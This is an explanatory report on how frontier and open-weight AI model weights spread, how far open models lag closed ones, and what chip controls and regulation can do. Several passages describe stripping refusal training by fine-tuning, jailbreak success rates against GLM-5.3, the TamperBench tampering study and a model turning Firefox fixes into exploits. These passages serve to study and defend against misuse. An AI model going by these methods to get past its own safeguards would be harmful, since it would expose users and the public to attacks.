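# Hardware and Regulation as Ways to Limit the Spread of Open-Weight AI Models, and the Security of Frontier Model Weights

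## What are model weights, and how do a model's abilities spread?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it responds to a request. Developers store them as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while others treat them as their most valuable asset. The most capable models can help attackers find security holes in software and help defenders close them, so governments and researchers have started to ask whether the weights should spread freely and what could slow their spread. Most proposals are either technical controls on the machines that hold or run a model or legal rules for the people who do.

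### How training produces a file

These models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one connection. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than a hundred experts contributed, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model for particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

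Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, or a university might adapt one to a language with few speakers. Because fine-tuning starts from finished weights, it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. It can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

Inference means using a model after it has been trained. The computer reads the weights, combines them with the user's request and calculates an answer. This doesn't change the weights, so a copy works exactly as well as the original and does not wear out. Inference needs hardware, and recent "reasoning" models need more of it because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

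The weights are also only part of the product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing, and many such services add filters that block harmful requests or answers. Those filters are separate software, so someone who copies only the weights does not get them.

How big is the file? The weights make up nearly all of what engineers call a model's parameters, and the size follows from how many parameters there are and how precisely the developer stores each one:

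size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model of one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one trillion bytes, or about 1 terabyte. At 16 bits it would take 2 terabytes, and at 4 bits half a terabyte. Developers often use fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, though this makes it somewhat less accurate.

The formula can be checked against Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a recent Chinese model with published weights. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) describes the weights as 4-bit, so the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The difference is probably because formats of this type store scaling factors alongside the numbers, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at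 higher precision. For the leading closed models, Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated several terabytes. Files of that size fit on one or two ordinary hard drives.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or a company that hosts the model, and everyone else uses it as a service. Some closed models are available only through an app. Others accept requests from customers' own programs through an application programming interface (API), and a few developers let customers fine-tune through the API. The model is still closed after fine-tuning, because the customer supplies the examples but the training happens on the provider's machines and the customer never receives the weights.

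"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", and people often misuse it. In software it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code under a permissive licence. For an AI model the equivalent would include the training code and training data as well as the weights, though experts still disagree about which parts a developer must share. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* points out that a company can publish the weights, hold back the data and code, and call the result open. Many open-weight licences also carry conditions. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

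The debate about spread centres on weights because they are enough for someone who only wants to use what a model can do. The missing data and code matter much less for that purpose, though they matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce the model or find out what went into it.

Nobody can recall a model after its weights are published. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers post most open-weight models, can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier for casual users. But this doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use after launch, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abusive customer, improve the safeguards, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things to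 a downloaded copy. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Chinese developers put Meta's open-weight models to military use, which Meta's licence forbids.

### Four routes by which a capability spreads

A model's abilities can spread in two ways. Someone can obtain its weights, through deliberate release or theft, or produce different weights with much the same abilities, through distillation or independent development.

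**Deliberate release.** The developer publishes the weights. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models released this way trailed the best closed ones by four months. In October, it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills alone (*Open-weight models*). Not everyone can use a model as soon as it is released, because some models, such as Kimi K3, need a powerful server to run.

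**Theft or leak.** An outsider can break in and steal the weights file, or an insider can copy it or accidentally release it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, recounts that in November 2026 the US start-up Fireworks AI confirmed that intruders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers. The company's first notice, a month earlier, had said that it had detected no access to customers' models. A thief who obtained a complete frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) would have its abilities without the research team, months of work or cost of training. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting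 that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

**Distillation** means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". The practice is common and often legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms. The student's developer sends the teacher a great many questions through the ordinary paid service and trains the student on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes using the teacher to clean errors out of existing training data and to grade the student's attempts at hard problems, so that training can reward the good ones.

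Anthropic said three Chinese companies carried out more than 16 million such exchanges through over 24,000 accounts, according to Toner, who directs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on a large scale (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)). Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so protecting the weights doesn't prevent it.

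Toner stressed, however, that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale. It replaces or shortens some phases of training, and the student model's developer still has to do the rest. It also cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs a teacher model that is already there.

**Independent development** happens when another team reaches the same level with its own people, data and chips. Toner warned the senators against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft, because Chinese researchers are inventive themselves. Ideas also spread easily, since a useful training trick may fit into a sentence and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some know-how is stolen. In 2023 an intruder took details of OpenAI's methods from the company's internal messages. A theft like that doesn't involve weights, but it makes independent development faster.

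The table lists these routes alongside three means of control. "Security" means protecting the weights. "Chip controls" covers both features inside advanced chips and limits on who may buy them, and "law" covers all other legal rules.

| Route | Security | Chip controls | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | None: the developer gives the file away | Partial: users still need chips; chips that refuse certain models are only a proposal | Strong before release, weak afterwards |
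| Theft or leak | Direct | Partial: a thief still needs chips to run the model | Can require protection and punish thieves within the courts' reach |
| Distillation | None: the student's developer needs only answers | Partial: training the student takes chips | Contract claims; a US bill would add penalties |
| Independent development | Very little, except where the same defences also protect know-how | Direct, though smuggling and more efficient training erode it | Can set duties for developers within its jurisdiction |

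No column covers every row, and that matters more than it may seem. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the time a given group needs to get hold of an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Each route has some chance per year of succeeding, and the group needs only one of them to work. If the routes are independent and their chances stay constant over time, the yearly rates simply add up:

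expected wait = 1 ÷ (rate₁ + rate₂ + rate₃ + rate₄)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four routes has a rate of 0.25 per year, so the expected wait is one year. Closing one route completely raises the wait only to 16 months, and closing three raises it to four years. The total rate may also depend on which group is of concern. A well-funded state agency has a fair chance by several routes, while a lone criminal may have almost no chance except through a public release.

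Assuming that the routes are independent makes the controls look more effective than they are. CNAS describes Chinese developers responding to American limits on chip sales by smuggling chips, building their own, renting computing power abroad, and turning to espionage and distillation, all at the same time. Restricting one route seems to have pushed developers toward the others.

### Two approaches to limiting the spread

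A hardware-based approach makes a use of a model technically hard. A regulatory approach makes it unlawful, or lawful only on certain conditions.

The hardware-based approach covers the equipment that guards the weights and the chips needed to run or train a model. Chips offer a means of control because they are physical objects. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas one party can keep a chip from another, and that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that report on its use or restrict it. One would let an owner prove where a chip is, and another would stop a chip from working without a valid licence. In its strictest form, such a feature enforces what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*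 (2025) calls a rule, which is a guarantee that a device cannot run any workload that breaks a given set of conditions. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts twenty hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement, some ready for use and others still speculative.

Regulation works through duties, permissions and penalties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A rule like this can apply to every model a company makes, whatever chips it used, but enforcement depends on someone discovering a breach and having the power to act on it. A restriction built into a chip doesn't need a court to enforce it, but it works only on chips that have it, and only as long as their owners haven't disabled it.

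In practice the two approaches overlap. Ansari observes that European-style compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, which a meter inside the chip could provide. Hardware restrictions can also exist without a law, since a chip owner might accept one voluntarily to reassure a rival or a customer.

A law may also require a hardware feature outright. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November, negotiators were still discussing it as part of the annual defence bill. The committee's version would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The blogger Laiba Rehman points out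 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill defines this phrase broadly. The definition includes software and periodic visits by inspectors, so the Commerce Department could accept audits and leave the chips themselves unchanged.

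## How far behind the frontier are open models and open tools?

Estimates published in the past year put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because some estimates compare general ability and others only hacking skill, and because researchers disagree about when one model has "caught up" with another. The lag matters because it is roughly how long anyone has to prepare before a new capability becomes available without restrictions.

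### How to calculate a lag

Take the best open-weight model available on a given date and look up its score on some test. Then look back for the first day on which a closed model scored at least as well. The lag is the time between the two dates:

lag on date t = t − (first date on which a closed model scored at least s)

Here s is the best open-weight score available on date t. The lag shortens immediately when a strong new open model is released, then grows by one day every day until a better one arrives.

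*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten that score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

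Epoch AI uses a more elaborate version of this method. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. In the data Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025. The closed frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

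These scores are estimates, though, and a difference of two points may be noise. Epoch therefore recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 passed that test against Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models of December, the lag would be measured from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and would be only two and a half months.

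Epoch got its four-month average by repeating the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that the gap since January 2023 averaged three months and 7 points. That one-month difference is smaller than the two-month effect of changing the rule, so it's weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

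A lag in months also doesn't show how much more the leading models can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months on tests by the evaluator METR, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time. By Mozilla's estimate, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag converts into a ratio:

closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

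Closed models can thus handle tasks about 74% longer than open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long. The gap in capability could therefore keep growing even if the lag never changed.

### The lag in hacking skills

Cyber skills have had the most attention because a model that finds and exploits security holes is immediately useful to attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as taking apart a program to see how it works, at levels from beginner to expert. It also tested them on simulated networks, where the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

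AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months as of July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On the narrow tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with a model almost seven months older than itself. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. The simulations also lack active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected company network.

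Epoch AI based its October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on a cyber version of its index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most test whether a model can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security hole). Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by then, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 (released in March) and GPT-5.5 at 162 (April). The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some scores are based on only a few tests.

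The two estimates are closer than they look, because Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already several weeks old. Counting from the end of August, when Z.ai had planned to publish the weights, the same scores give a lag of four to six months. Epoch's figure is therefore weaker evidence that the gap had stopped shrinking than it first seems.

### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2 is a good test case because several groups compared it with earlier models. AISI's results are above. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a third comparison, using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai also made its own claim about coding. The lags below are measured up to 16 June 2026, the day Z.ai released the model.

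| What the comparison covered | Closest closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, according to Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, UK test | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Cyber skills, US test | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| General ability, US test | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
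| Simulated cyberattacks, UK test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Estimates of how far the same open-weight model trailed the frontier ranged from two to seven months. Part of this variation reflects real differences in ability, since a model can be better at short tasks than at long ones. The rest comes from differences in how people test.

One problem is that a public benchmark's questions can leak into a model's training data, so the model may do well because it has seen the answers. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test, which is called "benchmaxxing" when taken too far. Private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret, are harder to game. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

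CAISI's results are consistent with this. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 solved 75% of problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Leakage may explain why the gap is larger on the private test, but that test may also be harder. When every good model scores near the top of an easy test, differences between them disappear.

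Private tests also have a bias in the other direction, because two problems would make the measured gap too wide. To keep their questions secret, testers often run a Chinese developer's model through another hosting company instead of the developer's own service, and mistakes in the hosting software can lower the model's scores. Closed developers have also had partial access to some tests that count as private.

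The choice of threshold matters as well, and two reasonable methods can give lags that differ by a factor of two for the same pair of companies. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview. On the index Raschka uses, R1 had caught up with o1-preview by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used different benchmarks and found R1 still 12 points short. By its count, an open model closed the gap only in May 2025, with an updated R1, a lag of eight and a half months.

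Release dates hide something else. A lag compares the days on which models became available, and the laboratory may have had the closed one for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues suggest about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, if it finished training in mid-February 2026. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 newsletter article, estimates that Z.ai needs only days. To compare when each laboratory *had* the capability, one has to correct for both delays:

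technical lag = measured lag + closed model's delay − open model's delay

Adding the closed delay of 114 days to the measured lag of four months, then subtracting the open delay of one week, gives a technical lag of about seven and a half months. The technical lag better reflects how far apart the laboratories are, but the measured lag is more useful for the public, because a model on a laboratory's private servers helps few defenders and, unless someone steals it, few attackers.

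These corrections leave out everyday usefulness. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and analysing data. No model did them reliably, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, where the closed models did best. At SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Cloutier works, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks the firm chose, but the staff preferred Fable for daily work.

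### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed laboratory made an advance that others then copied. They find that open models matched the closed model that started each era in about half the time it took in the previous era. The latest catch-up took 4.8 months measured from Claude Opus 4.5, or 6 months measured from GPT-5.2. But three eras allow only two such comparisons, and they chose the benchmarks and starting models by judgement.

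Other series show no such trend. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't take this projection seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has widened since. In the yaroslavvb series, the lag has moved between 2.2 and 9.8 months, so the trend over any short period depends heavily on which period is chosen.

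A reasonable estimate is that open models are three to seven months behind the frontier. The gap is closer to three months on well-known benchmarks and closer to seven on long or unfamiliar tasks. Open models are behind on every one of these measures, but not by years.

### From the data centre to the home computer

The best open-weight models are too big for ordinary computers. GLM-5.3 has around 750 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B would fit on that card, since it needs roughly 16 gigabytes at 4 bits.

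For home users, the relevant gap is the time it takes a small model to become as good as an earlier large one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The large agent models of 2026 may have widened that gap since then. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics card scored 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single server scored 10 points below. Because these differences are measured in points rather than months, they don't show whether the one-year figure still holds. Interconnects expects models with strong cyber skills to keep getting smaller.

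Controls tied to data centres, such as limits on chip sales, customer checks by cloud companies and chips that block certain workloads, act on large machines. Once a model with a given capability fits on a gaming graphics card, none of them can stop a single user from running it. If Epoch's estimate still holds, a data-centre control on that capability begins to fail within about a year.

Hardware controls still have some use once a model can run on a single graphics card. A person with one card can run only one or a few copies at a time, and slowly, so an attacker who wants thousands of copies running at once still needs many chips. The newest capabilities also stay in data centres until small models catch up, and frontier models are still trained there. The controls are therefore better suited to slowing progress at the frontier and limiting large-scale use than to keeping older capabilities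 away from individuals.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation, or copying answers from American models. Cutting off the copying would lengthen these companies' lag if they owe their progress mainly to it, but would barely change the lag otherwise.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. An unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

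Interconnects makes the fullest case that distillation is not the major factor in the small gap. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the improvement to much longer post-training. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks in simulated settings, and software rewards it for succeeding. The developer needs the settings, the computers to run thousands of them at once, and a good way to combine them, none of which a competitor's answers supply. Its other reasons for the small gap include skilled researchers with close ties to Tsinghua University, short release delays, and American data companies that sell training tasks to Chinese laboratories.

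There is also evidence on the other side. Interconnects itself mentions research showing that simple methods can extract the step-by-step reasoning of frontier models, which is much better training material than final answers. Cloutier and colleagues list distillation as one reason no advance stays secret for long. The timing is consistent with either explanation. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-5.5 since 23 April 2026, so developers who wanted to distil its cyber skills had almost four months before Z.ai announced a model close to the same level.

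Measuring distillation's share would require training the same model twice, once with a competitor's answers and once without. No developer has published such an experiment at the frontier. Counts of suspicious accounts and exchanges show that companies are distilling, but not how many months it saves. The exact share is therefore unknown, and the evidence supports no more than Toner's point that distillation shortens only part of the work.

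### Open tools

Weights are of little use without software. An inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM, loads the weights and answers requests. Compression software reduces the number of bits per weight. Agent software lets a model use a terminal, a browser or a file system over many steps. Safety tools test a model, filter its answers or search code for security holes. These tools lag when they don't yet work with a new open model, or when they are worse than what a closed company offers its customers.

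The first kind of delay seems short for inference engines. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report on it is dated 8 July. In those 22 days CAISI downloaded the weights, deployed them on rented servers and ran a full set of tests, so working software must have existed well before the end of that period. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its set-up was not reducing the model's performance.

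Compression need not add any delay if the developer does it. CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, apparently the same one that Z.ai serves to its own customers, and Kimi K3's published weights are already 4-bit. Volunteers often compress models further for home computers. Nobody seems to have systematically measured how long that takes or how much ability the smallest versions lose.

The gap in agent software is harder to judge. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, to the general public in May 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues credit its success to the combination of model and software. They note that GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks but was not better to use, because OpenAI's agent software was cruder at the time. So even a closed laboratory with a stronger model can be behind on tools. Evaluators usually run every model in their own test software,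 so estimates of the lag in months leave out differences in agent software. There appears to be no dated record of when open agent software matched each closed product.

The lag between open and closed safety tools has not been measured, though a few release dates are known. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that Cisco had released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for security holes in code. This was about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is exceptionally good at the same work. Without a direct comparison, the four months can't be treated as the time open tools took to match the closed model. Open tools for testing models are stronger, and CAISI ran one of its main cyber benchmarks in Inspect, an open framework from AISI.

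Mozilla's survey of developers suggests that tools hold open models back. Among respondents, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames tooling rather than capability, which the answers only partly support. Only 17% of respondents said the models were not good enough, and 23% complained that deployment was difficult, but the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of computing. Better software can reduce that cost but not remove it.

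### What several months buy defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and some researchers call it an "adaptation buffer". The argument assumes that a dangerous capability will spread sooner or later, so the first developer to reach it should give defenders early access. The defenders should then use the months before others catch up to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. On this view, a control can be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread.

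Anthropic tried this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders but not to the general public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits. They work for Anthropic, which benefits commercially when customers see closed models as safer. Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165, so the open model may not have fully caught up yet.

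Are five months enough? It depends on the slowest step:

the buffer is long enough if time to find + time to fix + time to install < lag

AI speeds up finding vulnerabilities more than it speeds up fixing them or installing the fixes. Programmers still have to fix each of the 10,000 vulnerabilities found, and users have to install the fixes. Publishing a fix can help attackers, since it reveals where the vulnerability was. Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits, for around $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, says hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

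Defenders also don't benefit equally from the buffer. A company in Project Glasswing had months of warning, but a small hospital outside it had none and may not get a comparable tool until an open model comes out, when attackers get it too. Supporters of open release make a good point that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. If early access stays narrow, most defenders will depend on open models to catch up.

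Nobody knows in advance how long a particular buffer will last. In July 2026 AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to repeating it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai's decision to wait lengthened the buffer by those two weeks.

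In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) read this as an admission that governments could no longer keep such skills from malicious users. The shortest estimates of the lag matter more for planning than the average, because attackers need only the first open model that is good enough. For cyber skills, that lag is about four months, and it would be shorter if someone stole a closed model's weights.

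## What does publishing a capable model's weights risk, and what does it give?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what people do with the model. Publishing the weights also lets researchers study the model, companies run it on their own machines, and defenders use it without asking permission. The developer can't provide these benefits without also creating the risks. Whether a particular release does more harm than good depends largely on what attackers and defenders could have used without it.

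### Why users can remove the safeguards

The filters and monitoring that protect a closed model are separate from its weights. A developer can publish the filters too, but anyone who runs the model can leave them off. The only protection contained in the weights is the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

Refusal training is fragile partly because it comes late. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge in pre-training. Developers usually teach it to refuse afterwards, which changes its behaviour but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can train the model further to stop refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites studies in which a few harmful examples were enough. Companies can also accidentally weaken the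 safeguards when they fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose.

When customers fine-tune a closed model, the provider can inspect their training examples, but nobody can check how people alter published weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

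Often an attacker doesn't need to alter the weights. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They were testing a competitor's product, but in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an outside security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the previous version, GLM-5.2.

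### How much tampering can safeguards survive?

Researchers use "tampering" to mean changing a model's weights or interfering with its internal calculations. They often measure resistance to tampering in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.

By that measure, most safeguards are weak. Casper and colleagues found that dozens of steps were enough to undo both ordinary refusal training and "unlearning", which tries to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. Papers that propose special defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack those defences, the best last several hundred steps. One likely reason is that inventors tend to train and test a defence against a narrow range of attacks, while outside teams can try any attack they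 like.

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such comparisons fair. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing and keeping the most harmful result. They scored how fully and convincingly each altered model answered dangerous requests, from 0 to 1. They excluded results where the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because some heavily altered models agreed to everything but had become too incompetent to be much use to an attacker.

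For each of the 21 models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defences built in, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of GLM-5.3, so the result doesn't show how many steps a very large model would withstand. But there is little reason to expect size alone to protect a model. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a realistic defence can only make the work burdensome.

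Even that may be hard to achieve. A model may resist thousands of training steps, but running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples could be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle it would be.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Anyone fine-tuning the model then has to teach it the subject from the beginning, which takes much more data and effort than unlocking what a model already knows.

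Filtering the training data is the most promising approach so far. In experiments that Casper and colleagues review, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological weapons, and some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In one of these experiments, in 2025, O'Brien and other researchers filtered the data using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Their filter also removed many harmless documents, which could make a model worse at ordinary biology.

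In the same experiment, the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This is a serious limit because many models can now search the web, which may let a user supply the missing knowledge without any fine-tuning. A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at searching for it, as a novice is, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Some unlearning methods stopped the model from using such documents, but they failed once someone tampered with the weights.

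Results also vary by subject and by how developers filter. One attempt on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. It works poorly on narrow topics, and it doesn't produce lasting good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

Filtering may help least with hacking skills, where open models are already causing the most concern. A programmer who wants to close a security hole needs to understand how someone could exploit it, so removing the attacker's knowledge would probably remove the defender's too. Researchers don't yet know whether filtering can separate the two.

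### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

Epoch AI tested how much damage an attacker with little skill could do with such a model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it enters the public code.

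The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to work in a realistic offline environment. It had to produce a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

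The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building the environment and early trials, or more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal starting from nothing would pay some of the same costs, but only once. Either figure is small compared with what a gang could earn by stealing passwords from a browser with 200 million users.

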